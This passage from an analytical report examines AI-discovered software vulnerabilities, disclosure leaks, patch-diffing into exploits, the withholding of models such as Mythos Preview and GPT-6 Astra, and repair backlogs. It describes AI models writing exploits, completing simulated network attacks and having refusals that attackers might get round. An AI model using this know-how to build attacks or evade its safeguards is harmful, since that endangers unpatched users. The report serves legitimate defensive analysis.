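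The embargo covered only part of the information. Kernel developers commonly fix a flaw in public without saying why the change matters, hoping that nobody will notice it among the many other changes. This can work when attackers don't know what to look for, but by early May they had a good idea. Copy Fail was about a week old and famous, and The Record reported that Theori, the firm behind it, had said its scans had found more flaws in the same area of the kernel. Spengler's remark then pointed to the exact change. None of these hints contained an exploit, but each reduced the amount of code a reader had to examine, which is how Bostrom's attention hazard causes harm.

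Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, also found part of Dirty Frag independently, and reported that flaw to the maintainers nine hours after Kim did. SiCk's page credits them both. Such a short gap should have alarmed anyone estimating how long Kim's secret would last. But this rediscovery did no harm. Chen went to the maintainers, and attackers didn't have the flaw until somebody read the repair.

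No Linux distribution had a patch ready when the exploit became public, and Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

### Several finders of a PHP flaw, and a video

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that tens of millions of web applications depend on, repaired two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server. Hindustan Times reports that two members of a cyber-defence consortium led by OpenAI found the problem independently. The Hacker News credits researchers at OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Calif. Lbath and colleagues also count three parties and say all three reported it within six weeks.

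Members of one consortium may well have had access to the same models, although there is no mention of this in these accounts. If they did, the case resembles the benchmark results in which similar systems found the same easy flaws, and it is weaker evidence about a rival with a different model. Either way, all three finders reported privately, and no known fourth finder leaked the details.

The details came out in the last day before the patch. PHP's maintainers announced 18 hours ahead that it was coming, so that defenders could be ready to install it. Governments advised organisations to disconnect affected systems in the meantime, and several European government websites went offline. Then somebody accidentally released a demonstration video, and outsiders, some of them using AI, worked out the flaw from it. A security company also published its version of the fix six hours early, which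 gave attackers more information about the flaw. PHP released the patch on 21 October, a day after the first details leaked and a day before the planned full disclosure.

The 18-hour warning revealed to attackers that PHP had a severe flaw, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and it led to the details being public for hours before a patch was. But it also let people switch off their servers before the details leaked. Whether the warning helped overall depends on how many people did so, and nobody has published a count.

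Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, report that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, saw attempts to exploit the flaw before its public disclosure, though it was unsure whether they had worked on real systems. The paper doesn't date the attempts. The leak explains them if they came in the hours after the video, but if they came earlier, either an attacker had found the flaw or someone who knew about it had talked. Syed and Khan also warn that the evidence doesn't justify saying that the attackers used AI.

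In both Dirty Frag and the PHP case, honest people rediscovered the flaw within hours or weeks, and attackers could read about it because of something the defenders released. A finder who considers only rediscovery will overestimate how long the flaw will stay secret. If a leak has a constant chance h per year, the chance that the secret survives to time t falls from exp(−mLt) to exp(−(mL + h)t). But h isn't constant. It is probably small while five people know, and it jumps when the repair becomes public or when maintainers start to warn thousands of administrators.

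### Reading the flaw from the patch

Every patch reveals something about the flaw it removes. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one and see which lines changed. A new check on the length of some input, for example, suggests that the old version handled overlong input badly. An attacker then only has to work out how to reach that code in a copy that its owner hasn't updated. The comparison takes more work when software is sold without its source code, because the attacker has to reconstruct what the changed instructions do.

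Turning a security patch into a working exploit used to take an experienced person days. Anand tried it on React, a popular toolkit for building websites, after its developers had released several security patches. He downloaded the changes, asked a language model for help, and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. Anand is a skilled attacker whose team had reached the finals of a leading hacking competition three times, and React's source code is public, so a novice facing a closed program would be slower. Lbath and colleagues cite similar results from other tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote exploits for web browsers within hours of a public patch, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox from information public on the day of each release. According to the security company Securonix, after a serious flaw in the website software WordPress came to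 light in July, exploits made by using AI to help compare the patched code with the old code were public before most administrators had updated.

An attacker who can turn a patch into an exploit in 30 minutes instead of five days gains relatively little against users who are slow to update. Suppose half the users install a patch within four weeks and the rest follow at the same rate. After five days, 88% are still unprotected, so even the slower attacker can target most of them. The faster attacker can target nearly all of them and has five more days to do so. The gain is much larger against users who install patches within a day or two, because they used to be patched before an exploit existed.

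### Attack times that have not shortened

If attackers were using AI this way on a large scale, we would expect the time from disclosure to attack to fall. Lbath and colleagues found no such fall when they compared the date of each flaw's CVE record with the date it was added to the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Figures from the security company Mandiant, which measures something different, do suggest a fall.

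| Measure | Earlier years | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days in each year, 2022 to 2025 | also 2 to 5 days (2026, records to mid-July) |
| Share of listings made on or before the day of the record | 24% to 30% in each year, 2022 to 2025 | also 24% to 30% (2026, records to mid-July) |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days, 2020 to 2025 | 5 days (2026) |
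| Mandiant's mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days (2018 and 2019), 5 days (2023) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |

Mandiant's figure of −7 days means that the average first attack came a week before the patch. Attackers can't copy a patch that doesn't exist yet, so the negative number must come from attacks on zero-days, not from faster reading of patches. A few zero-days that attackers had used for months can also lower an average much more than a median. Most of the drop in Mandiant's average, from 63 days to five, happened by 2023, before AI models were finding serious flaws in real software. The series is therefore good evidence that attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists, but poor evidence that AI has sped them up.

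The CISA figures also have weaknesses. A median of two to five days can't fall much, and it covers only flaws listed within 90 days of their record. The listing date is when CISA had its evidence, which may be well after the first attack, and the figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. The 2026 figures stop at records from mid-July, so they also leave out the PHP case and everything else that autumn.

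Lbath and colleagues suggest that either defenders have handled many more findings without slowing down, or attackers aren't yet using these systems at scale or in ways the catalogue captures. They say they can't determine which from the records. The second explanation seems at least as likely for now, because a criminal who can already break into thousands of unpatched machines with last year's exploits has little need to be first with a new one. But the tests show that a capable person with a good model can turn a patch into an exploit in hours, and the WordPress and Dirty Frag cases show that some people do. Defenders would be unwise to assume that most criminals will keep relying on old exploits, because the tools are already available to buy and criminals could switch faster than an annual median would reveal.

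### Attackers who search for themselves

The duplicates come mostly from honest people who use similar tools to search popular code, where a discovery brings money or credit. Attackers don't report what they find, and they may search different programs.

If these attackers were increasingly finding flaws that honest researchers held under embargo, a growing share of the flaws in CISA's catalogue should have been listed there on or before the day of their disclosure in a CVE record. That share stayed between 24% and 30% up to mid-July, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, also finds it flat. This is mildly reassuring for anyone running an embargo, and it is about the only systematic evidence on the point. It can't settle the matter, because careful spies avoid detection and the share doesn't include flaws that only attackers ever found.

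In May 2026 Google said it had high confidence that a criminal group had used AI to help find a software flaw and develop a way to exploit it. Expansión, a Mexican business magazine, reports that Google declined to name the software, the group or the model, and that the company's researchers did not believe the model was Anthropic's Mythos or Google's own Gemini. If they are right, restricting Mythos to selected partners did not stop this group, because it could use another capable model.

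Google's finding shows that the dangerous share m is above zero among people who search with AI, but a single case can't show how far above. The case is also hard to connect with rediscovery because, without the name of the software, outsiders can't check whether an honest researcher had already reported the same flaw and was waiting for a patch when the criminals found it. Lbath and colleagues list other incidents in which attackers used AI agents, but they found no source that could attribute a measurable share of break-ins to those agents.

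## How long does it help to withhold the discovery system itself?

A developer whose AI model finds thousands of flaws can withhold the model from the public as well as the details of each flaw. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. How long the restriction delayed attackers depends on how soon other systems became as good at finding flaws.

Withholding a discovery system stops protecting the flaws it finds reliably once a rival builds an equally good system. Those flaws all come within the rival's reach at once, whereas secret flaws usually come out one at a time, as people happen on them. In the earlier invented case, half of a system's finds are core flaws, each of which a similar system has a 90% chance of finding in one run, and half are lucky finds, each with a 1% chance. If the first system has found 1,000 flaws and nobody has repaired them, a rival that makes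 ten runs over the same code will find practically all 500 core flaws and about 48 of the lucky finds. The other 450 or so may stay secret for years, even though the rival's system is just as good.

Unlike a finding, a discovery system can stay under its developer's control after it is shared. Under managed access, only vetted users get a system or a finding. If they use the model on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor them and cut off anyone who misuses it, but nobody can make a recipient forget a flaw. The developer loses that control if the model's parameters leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and the parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

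### Nine months with GPT-2

The best-known early attempt to withhold a model involved GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator that doesn't search for hazards. OpenAI had built four sizes and released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, followed by larger ones in May and August. The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI wanted time to study the risks at each size and to let researchers prepare for misuse.

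By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet released a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The two master's students at Brown University published theirs between OpenAI's August release and its last one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write that the students had no experience with language models. They adapted the code of a similar model and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

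Other groups had GPT-2's capability within six months. The public got it a little later because most of the groups that could have published chose not to. OpenAI had also made copying easier by describing the model in a paper, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that obscurity could no longer work once OpenAI had done that and released the smaller versions. A developer that published nothing might have kept its lead for longer.

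It is unclear whether OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 prevented any harm. When the delay ended, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although smaller versions had been public for much of that time. This suggests the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, so GPT-2 is a good test of how fast people copy a model but not of whether withholding one protects anybody.

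### Three clocks for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The question of how long this lead lasted has three answers, depending on who has to catch up:

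- The rival clock runs until another laboratory has an equally capable model, whoever is allowed to use it.
- The public clock runs until ordinary customers can use such a model with safeguards that block dangerous requests.
- The open clock runs until anyone can run such a model without safeguards, most likely because somebody releases an open-weight model.

An attacker who can trick a public model into helping him has to wait only until a comparable model is available to the public. Otherwise, he has to wait until the parameters of a comparable model are openly released, unless he steals a model or works for a state with a good laboratory of its own. Anthropic doesn't release the parameters of its models anyway, so withholding Mythos Preview could delay attackers only until they got something comparable elsewhere.

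### The rival clock: 16 days to a near match

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also finished it in 3 of 10. Anthropic gave its partners the newer version as well, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

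Ten runs are too few to say much about a gap of this size, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Tests of exploit writing are more informative. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking over the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, using 41 flaws that Google has repaired. ExploitGym counts the working exploits a model writes for 898 repaired flaws in many programs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives the scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives those for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

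| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network attacks in 10 runs | 3, later 6 | 3 | 1 |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2 | 40.7 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym exploits, of 898 | 157 | 120 | not given |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined several cyber tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. By this measure, OpenAI was about four months of ordinary progress behind Anthropic, even though the two models' dates are only 16 days apart. Epoch AI adds that an early version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, which may explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

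By July, four closed models on public sale had completed AISI's network attack, and the strongest succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten, about as often as the newer Mythos Preview. With their safeguards off, the leading American models averaged 76.2 on ExploitBench, well above Mythos Preview's score, The Decoder reports. A rival therefore caught up with Mythos Preview after 16 days if a near match counts, and perhaps by July if the rival has to be fully equal. The July date is uncertain because some of the leading models may have been Anthropic's own.

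Anthropic's lead also seems to have been much larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 exploits for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but much cheaper models could re-find most of AISLE's flaws, which also suggests that the lead in finding flaws was smaller. The restriction probably did more to delay attackers who needed working attack code than those who only wanted to know where the flaws were.

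### The public clock depends on the safeguards

GPT-5.5 was on public sale from its release, so ordinary customers could use a near match for Mythos Preview after 16 days. Anthropic itself took about two months, releasing Claude Fable 5 in June. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5 for general use, with unprecedented limits on what users can do.

In practice, those limits kept much of the cyber capability from the public. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron complain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that Fable blocks anything to do with security. Honest researchers outside the programme had to wait for Anthropic to admit them. It added roughly 150 organisations on 2 June and opened three tiers of vetted access on 6 October, according to CNA. Maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the Defense tier, which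 covers work such as analysing malicious software, but the two less restricted tiers are open only to organisations. An independent researcher could therefore have waited six months for restricted use of the kind of model that Glasswing partners had before the announcement.

How long withholding Mythos Preview delayed attackers depends on how well the safeguards work. In May Anthropic said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. If so, a determined attacker may have had something close to Mythos Preview from 23 April, and withholding it delayed him by about two weeks. If the safeguards do stop an attacker, a public release with safeguards would have protected against him just as well, so the main benefit of withholding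 the model was to give Anthropic time to build them.

### The open clock was still running in July

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measures this lag by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released that February, on short tasks, but on a simulated network attack it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

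Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. That put it roughly level with Opus 4.6, which dated from early February, five to six months before. Kimi K3 never gained full control in ExploitBench. After three and a half months, open models had therefore still not matched Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3's later attacks on Firefox show progress since then, but they don't provide a direct comparison with Mythos Preview.

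If we add the usual lag of four to seven months to 7 April, an open-weight match should have come between August and November 2026. That assumes open-weight models repeat Mythos Preview's jump on the usual schedule, which AISI warns its measurements can't predict. If they instead stay the usual distance behind the old trend, they would need 11 to 14 months, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. A match would then come between March and June 2027.

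Rivals could catch up sooner by copying. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but badly at writing exploits, since Fable's safeguards block the answers that would have taught it how. The accusation is unproven and the explanation is a guess, though it fits the scores. If the explanation is right, safeguards on a public model also delay open models from catching up, by keeping dangerous answers out of rivals' training data.

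Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can afford many more attempts. AISI paid about $85 for a full-length run of the network attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and estimates that one with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19, so the price of one Opus run would cover about 70 V4-Pro runs. V4-Pro is weaker, and repeated attempts may not make up for that, but nobody can monitor these runs or withdraw the model.

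### What people predicted in the spring

Most of the forecasts made that spring were about Chinese or open-weight models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up in finding flaws in about six months, or around October (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind American ones. On 5 May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Chinese models would equal Mythos in six to 12 months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

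Stamos's forecast covered only finding flaws, which makes it easier to meet. In Hacktron's test on a small web application, open-weight models were slightly behind the best closed ones, so he may have been about right. At writing exploits, open-weight models in July were well short of Mythos Preview. Amodei's window runs from November 2026 to May 2027, so his forecast could still prove right under either projection above.

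On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, predicted that Mythos-level models would be "widely available" in six to 12 months. If public models with safeguards count, this happened sooner than they predicted, because by July the strongest public model was completing AISI's network attack about as often as Mythos Preview had. If only open-weight models count, it is too early to judge the forecast, because the predicted period began in late November. Anyone who uses such a forecast to plan repairs needs to know which kind of availability it means.

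### Did the announcement help rivals catch up?

Bostrom's idea hazard applies to discovery systems as well as to their findings. By announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic told every other laboratory that a general-purpose model could find and exploit flaws in all the major operating systems. Such a hint can help a lot. Clifford Cocks needed one evening to solve a problem that he knew should have an answer.

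OpenAI probably learnt little from the announcement, because developing a model like GPT-5.5 takes far longer than 16 days, so most of the work must already have been done. Anthropic also says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for cyber tasks. The model's cyber skill came from better coding and reasoning, which every leading laboratory was already pursuing. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models.

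This reply is weaker for laboratories that were further behind. They could learn from the announcement that exploit writing was worth training for, and from the published benchmarks how high a score was possible. Kimi K3's poor exploit scores suggest that Moonshot hadn't gained much from this information by July, but it had had only three and a half months to use it.

Complete silence wasn't possible, though, because Anthropic had accidentally leaked the model's existence two weeks earlier, according to Platformer. Mosk also shows that the number of flaws Glasswing companies disclosed nearly doubled in March, when the launch partners were already using the model. A rival who noticed might have guessed the reason, as Flerov did from the missing physics papers. The announcement also carried a risk, according to Platformer, because it gave thieves more reason to steal the model.

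### Was it marketing?

ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that some critics suggested Anthropic's caution was at least partly marketing. AI companies have often advertised their products' power by warning of their dangers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company was cautious because such capabilities would soon spread to people who wouldn't use them safely, and defenders needed a head start. Anthropic also said its safeguards weren't ready and that it wanted to refine them on a less dangerous model first.

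The independent tests count strongly against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. They don't show why it withheld the model, since a real danger can also be excellent publicity. Amodei has said that withholding the model hurt Anthropic commercially, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic also didn't give up all the income, because it set a price for partners who used up their free credits. Critics have a better argument in how quickly rival models became publicly available. In April, Anthropic still had a reason to restrict its model because GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits, but that reason had largely gone by July.

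### GPT-6 Astra, public except for its cyber skills

By contrast, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after naming it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

AISI later tested Astra with its safeguards off on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. The network had no deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and the models were given a goal but no method. Astra succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No human defenders responded, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models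 reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended.

These results compare only OpenAI's models, so they don't show when a rival will match Astra. Astra's cyber skills were out of public reach for almost no time, because customers got the model itself from the start and only its refusals block those skills. Someone who finds a way round the refusals gets access immediately, whereas an outsider had no version of Mythos Preview to try in April. If AISI's usual lag holds, an open-weight model would match Astra between January and April 2027. It may take longer, because GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure suggests that Astra was another jump in ability.

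Meanwhile, the withheld capability has become cheaper. Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. By the start of December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168.

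## What do defenders do with the time?

Keeping a flaw secret helps most when defenders use the delay to remove it. Somebody has to find the flaw, check that it is real and report it to the maintainers. The maintainers then write a fix and release it, and users install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps, so flaws now pile up at the later stages.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

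Anthropic uses its Claude models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, to search open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the results gave these totals for the preceding year:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
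| Reports to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 629 |

Most candidate flaws are held up before any maintainer hears of them. Six security firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write the report. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace of the whole process. At least 28,000 candidates were still waiting for a review or a report. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after a review. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many others.

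Anthropic intends to tell the defenders about the flaws, but repairs don't begin until it does. In the meantime, a rival with a similar system can probably find many of the same flaws.

Anthropic could skip the review, as it already does for some flaws, including when maintainers ask for unreviewed findings. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, so about 6% of unreviewed reports would be false. But Lbath and colleagues, using a slightly different split of the same reports, calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reviewed flaws and only 5% of those sent directly. Review may explain part of the gap by improving the reports. The direct reports may also be newer or concern less serious flaws.

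Besides weeding out false reports, reviewers check how severe each flaw is. Of 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, the outside firms agreed on 170 (56%) and rated most of the others one step lower. They agreed on 96% of the flaws that Claude rated high. Claude's ratings were least reliable at the top of the list, which matters most to a maintainer who has time for only one repair this week.

### Why the count of patches lags behind

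The 629 patches cover 12% of the reported flaws, but the number is probably too low because Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about. Some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory, which makes it easier to miss.

Many of the reports are also too recent to have led to a patch. Nine of the ten newest entries in Anthropic's ledger are dated 31 October, and Anthropic had reported all nine flaws by 2 November, but two days is too little time to expect a fix.

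Suppose every report leads to a patch after exactly 100 days. If reports arrive at a steady pace for seven months, about half will have a patch by the end. If the number of reports doubles every two months, only about a third will, even though maintainers are repairing everything. Delay alone would explain a share of 12% only if reports doubled about every 33 days, which is very fast, although a recent burst of direct reports would have a similar effect. The most likely explanation is a mixture of recent reports, fixes that Anthropic missed and flaws that maintainers have left alone.

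In another way, the figure of 629 overstates the progress, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anybody has installed it.

### Who gets their reports repaired

Low repair rates are not peculiar to Anthropic or to AI. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes that report flaws:

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI system | 87 | 94% |
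| Project Zero, Google's human researchers, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, fuzzing built into projects' own routines, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, automated fuzzing of Linux, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet, run by the security company Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |

Projects repaired nearly everything in the two small, carefully chosen batches, but only about a quarter of what syzbot and Patch the Planet sent in bulk. The syzbot figures date from before AI models did this work, so maintainers were leaving bulk reports unrepaired long before 2026. OSS-Fuzz sent even more reports, and projects repaired a much larger share of them, perhaps because its findings go straight into a project's normal work. The programmes also differ in which software they search and how serious the flaws are, so the way of reporting may not be the main cause of the difference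 in repair rates.

A low share doesn't prove that a programme should send fewer reports. Anthropic's 629 patches are nearly eight times Big Sleep's 82. The extra reports do harm if they take up time that maintainers would have spent on worse flaws, or if they spread knowledge of flaws that nobody will repair.

Companies that search their own code skip the reporting stage. Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser, shipped many times more security fixes than before, and so did Microsoft and Google's Chrome team. The number of public CVE records that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while the number from outside issuers, such as researchers and reward programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Finding flaws faster seems to help most when the finder can also change the code.

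### Did Glasswing strengthen defence?

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, relied on the same advantage. Its launch partners, which make much of the world's operating systems, browsers and network equipment, could use the model on their own products and on open-source software. Anthropic also pledged up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic said that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

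Disclosures were rising across the industry, so comparing counts from before and after the launch would have credited Glasswing with that rise. Mosk instead compared disclosures by 13 Glasswing companies, including Anthropic, with those by 267 Chinese companies from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from all its models, so none could join later, as many other companies may have when Glasswing expanded in June.

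The method assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures by Glasswing companies and Chinese companies would have grown by the same proportion. To compare large and small companies by growth, Mosk took the logarithm of 1 + N, where N is a company's disclosures in a month. This figure rose by 0.784 more for Glasswing companies than for Chinese ones. Since exp(0.784) is about 2.19, Glasswing companies' disclosures grew by about 120% relative to those of Chinese companies. For the average Glasswing company, which had disclosed 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month.

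The increase was larger, about 150%, for flaws that can do the most damage. A test that treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier showed no effect, which is some evidence that the two groups weren't already diverging.

But Chinese companies are an awkward comparison because they are mostly smaller, disclose under different rules and have AI tools of their own. Mosk also compared the Glasswing companies with 26 large companies outside China, stopping in May because some of these may have gained access in June. This gave an estimate of 0.339, or about 40%, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to a doubling. The 26 companies are more like the Glasswing members, but two months is a short time to see the effect. The size of the gain is therefore much less certain than it would seem from the 120% estimate alone.

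It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. The average Glasswing company went from finding about four flaws a month internally to finding 32, which is the best evidence that access mattered. But internally found flaws account for only about a third of the rise, or two-fifths on a broader count. Outsiders' reports to the same companies roughly tripled, and most outside researchers did not have the model. Some outsiders may have had access through another Glasswing member. Others presumably used public models on famous products, in which case the estimate includes a change that would have happened anyway.

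Disclosing more flaws can lower the share that attackers exploit without preventing any attacks. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers use none of the new ones, the share halves. The share of Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies, from a starting level of 1.4%, but that alone does not show that attacks fell. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably relative to the large companies outside China, although the data could rule out only a doubling and not a moderate rise or fall.

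Mosk accepts that this doesn't yet show that defenders got ahead of attackers. Attackers probably developed many of that summer's zero-days before the launch, and they use only about four a month against Glasswing products, so a real benefit might take longer to appear. The study supports the claim that Glasswing companies removed more flaws, but it doesn't show whether attackers would have used them.

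Glasswing may also have led researchers to look for flaws in the code of companies without the model. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there, compared with researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline may be part of an earlier trend. If the shift is real, neglected software gets searched more thoroughly, but its makers also receive more reports and may have fewer people to fix the flaws.

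### Repair times have hardly moved

Companies typically take three to four months to fix a flaw that an outsider reports. Lbath and colleagues studied 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The programme gives makers 120 days, which probably partly explains why the median stays just below that. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

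Chrome is faster. Its median for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. The median for reports that named an AI system as the finder was 16 to 26 days. This may be because AI systems supply better demonstrations of a flaw, perhaps with a draft repair, or because they report flaws that are easier to fix or that Google treats as more urgent.

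The difference affects how long a secret has to last. If someone dangerous would take a year on average to find a given flaw, the chance of them finding it within 100 days is about 24%, compared with about 5% within 20 days.

Mosk found no slowdown at the Glasswing companies either. Using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to 116 software makers, he ruled out an increase of more than about 13% in the companies' repair times relative to other makers. So the large companies seem to have kept up with the extra disclosures.

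That conclusion covers only the flaws they repaired and disclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies. At that pace, it would take 21 months to disclose the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners found in the first month or so, if all of them were in those companies' products and nobody found any more. Other organisations probably have to repair some of them, but a substantial backlog of undisclosed flaws still seems likely.

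The median repair time can stay the same while such a queue grows, because it includes only flaws that have been fixed. If a maintainer repairs ten flaws a month and always takes the newest reports first, each repaired flaw will have waited only a few days, however many older reports remain unfixed. The share of reports that maintainers repair is a better warning sign, and it is low for reports sent in bulk.

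### Patches that don't work

If repair is the slow part, an obvious remedy is to have AI write the patches too, and Lbath and colleagues found good evidence that it can. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and Linux kernel maintainers have merged fixes written by other AI systems. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired 80% of the known flaws in a benchmark, almost as many as two leading OpenAI models.

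Other tests are less encouraging. In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a report on patches that language models had written for complex, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Its title describes these patches as often flawed "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". OpenAI, by contrast, says engineers had to withdraw only 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a service for selected partners. Both findings can be true, because routine vulnerabilities are easier to repair than complex new ones. Engineers also withdraw a patch when it breaks something, and they notice that sooner than a hole the patch failed to close.

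People write incomplete patches too. In an earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. AI patches should therefore be judged by whether, after checking, they fail more often than that.

Suppose that 80% of AI-written patches work, as in the benchmark, and that a second AI system checks them with 85% accuracy, the rate at which an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading in one test. If the checker is equally accurate on good and bad patches, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the system that wrote them, only about 4% of the patches it accepts will be bad. That would compare well with the human record, though the checker would also reject 15% of the good patches. But the two systems' mistakes are probably related, because AI models tend to miss the same flaws, so the checker may well overlook a hole that the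 writer missed.

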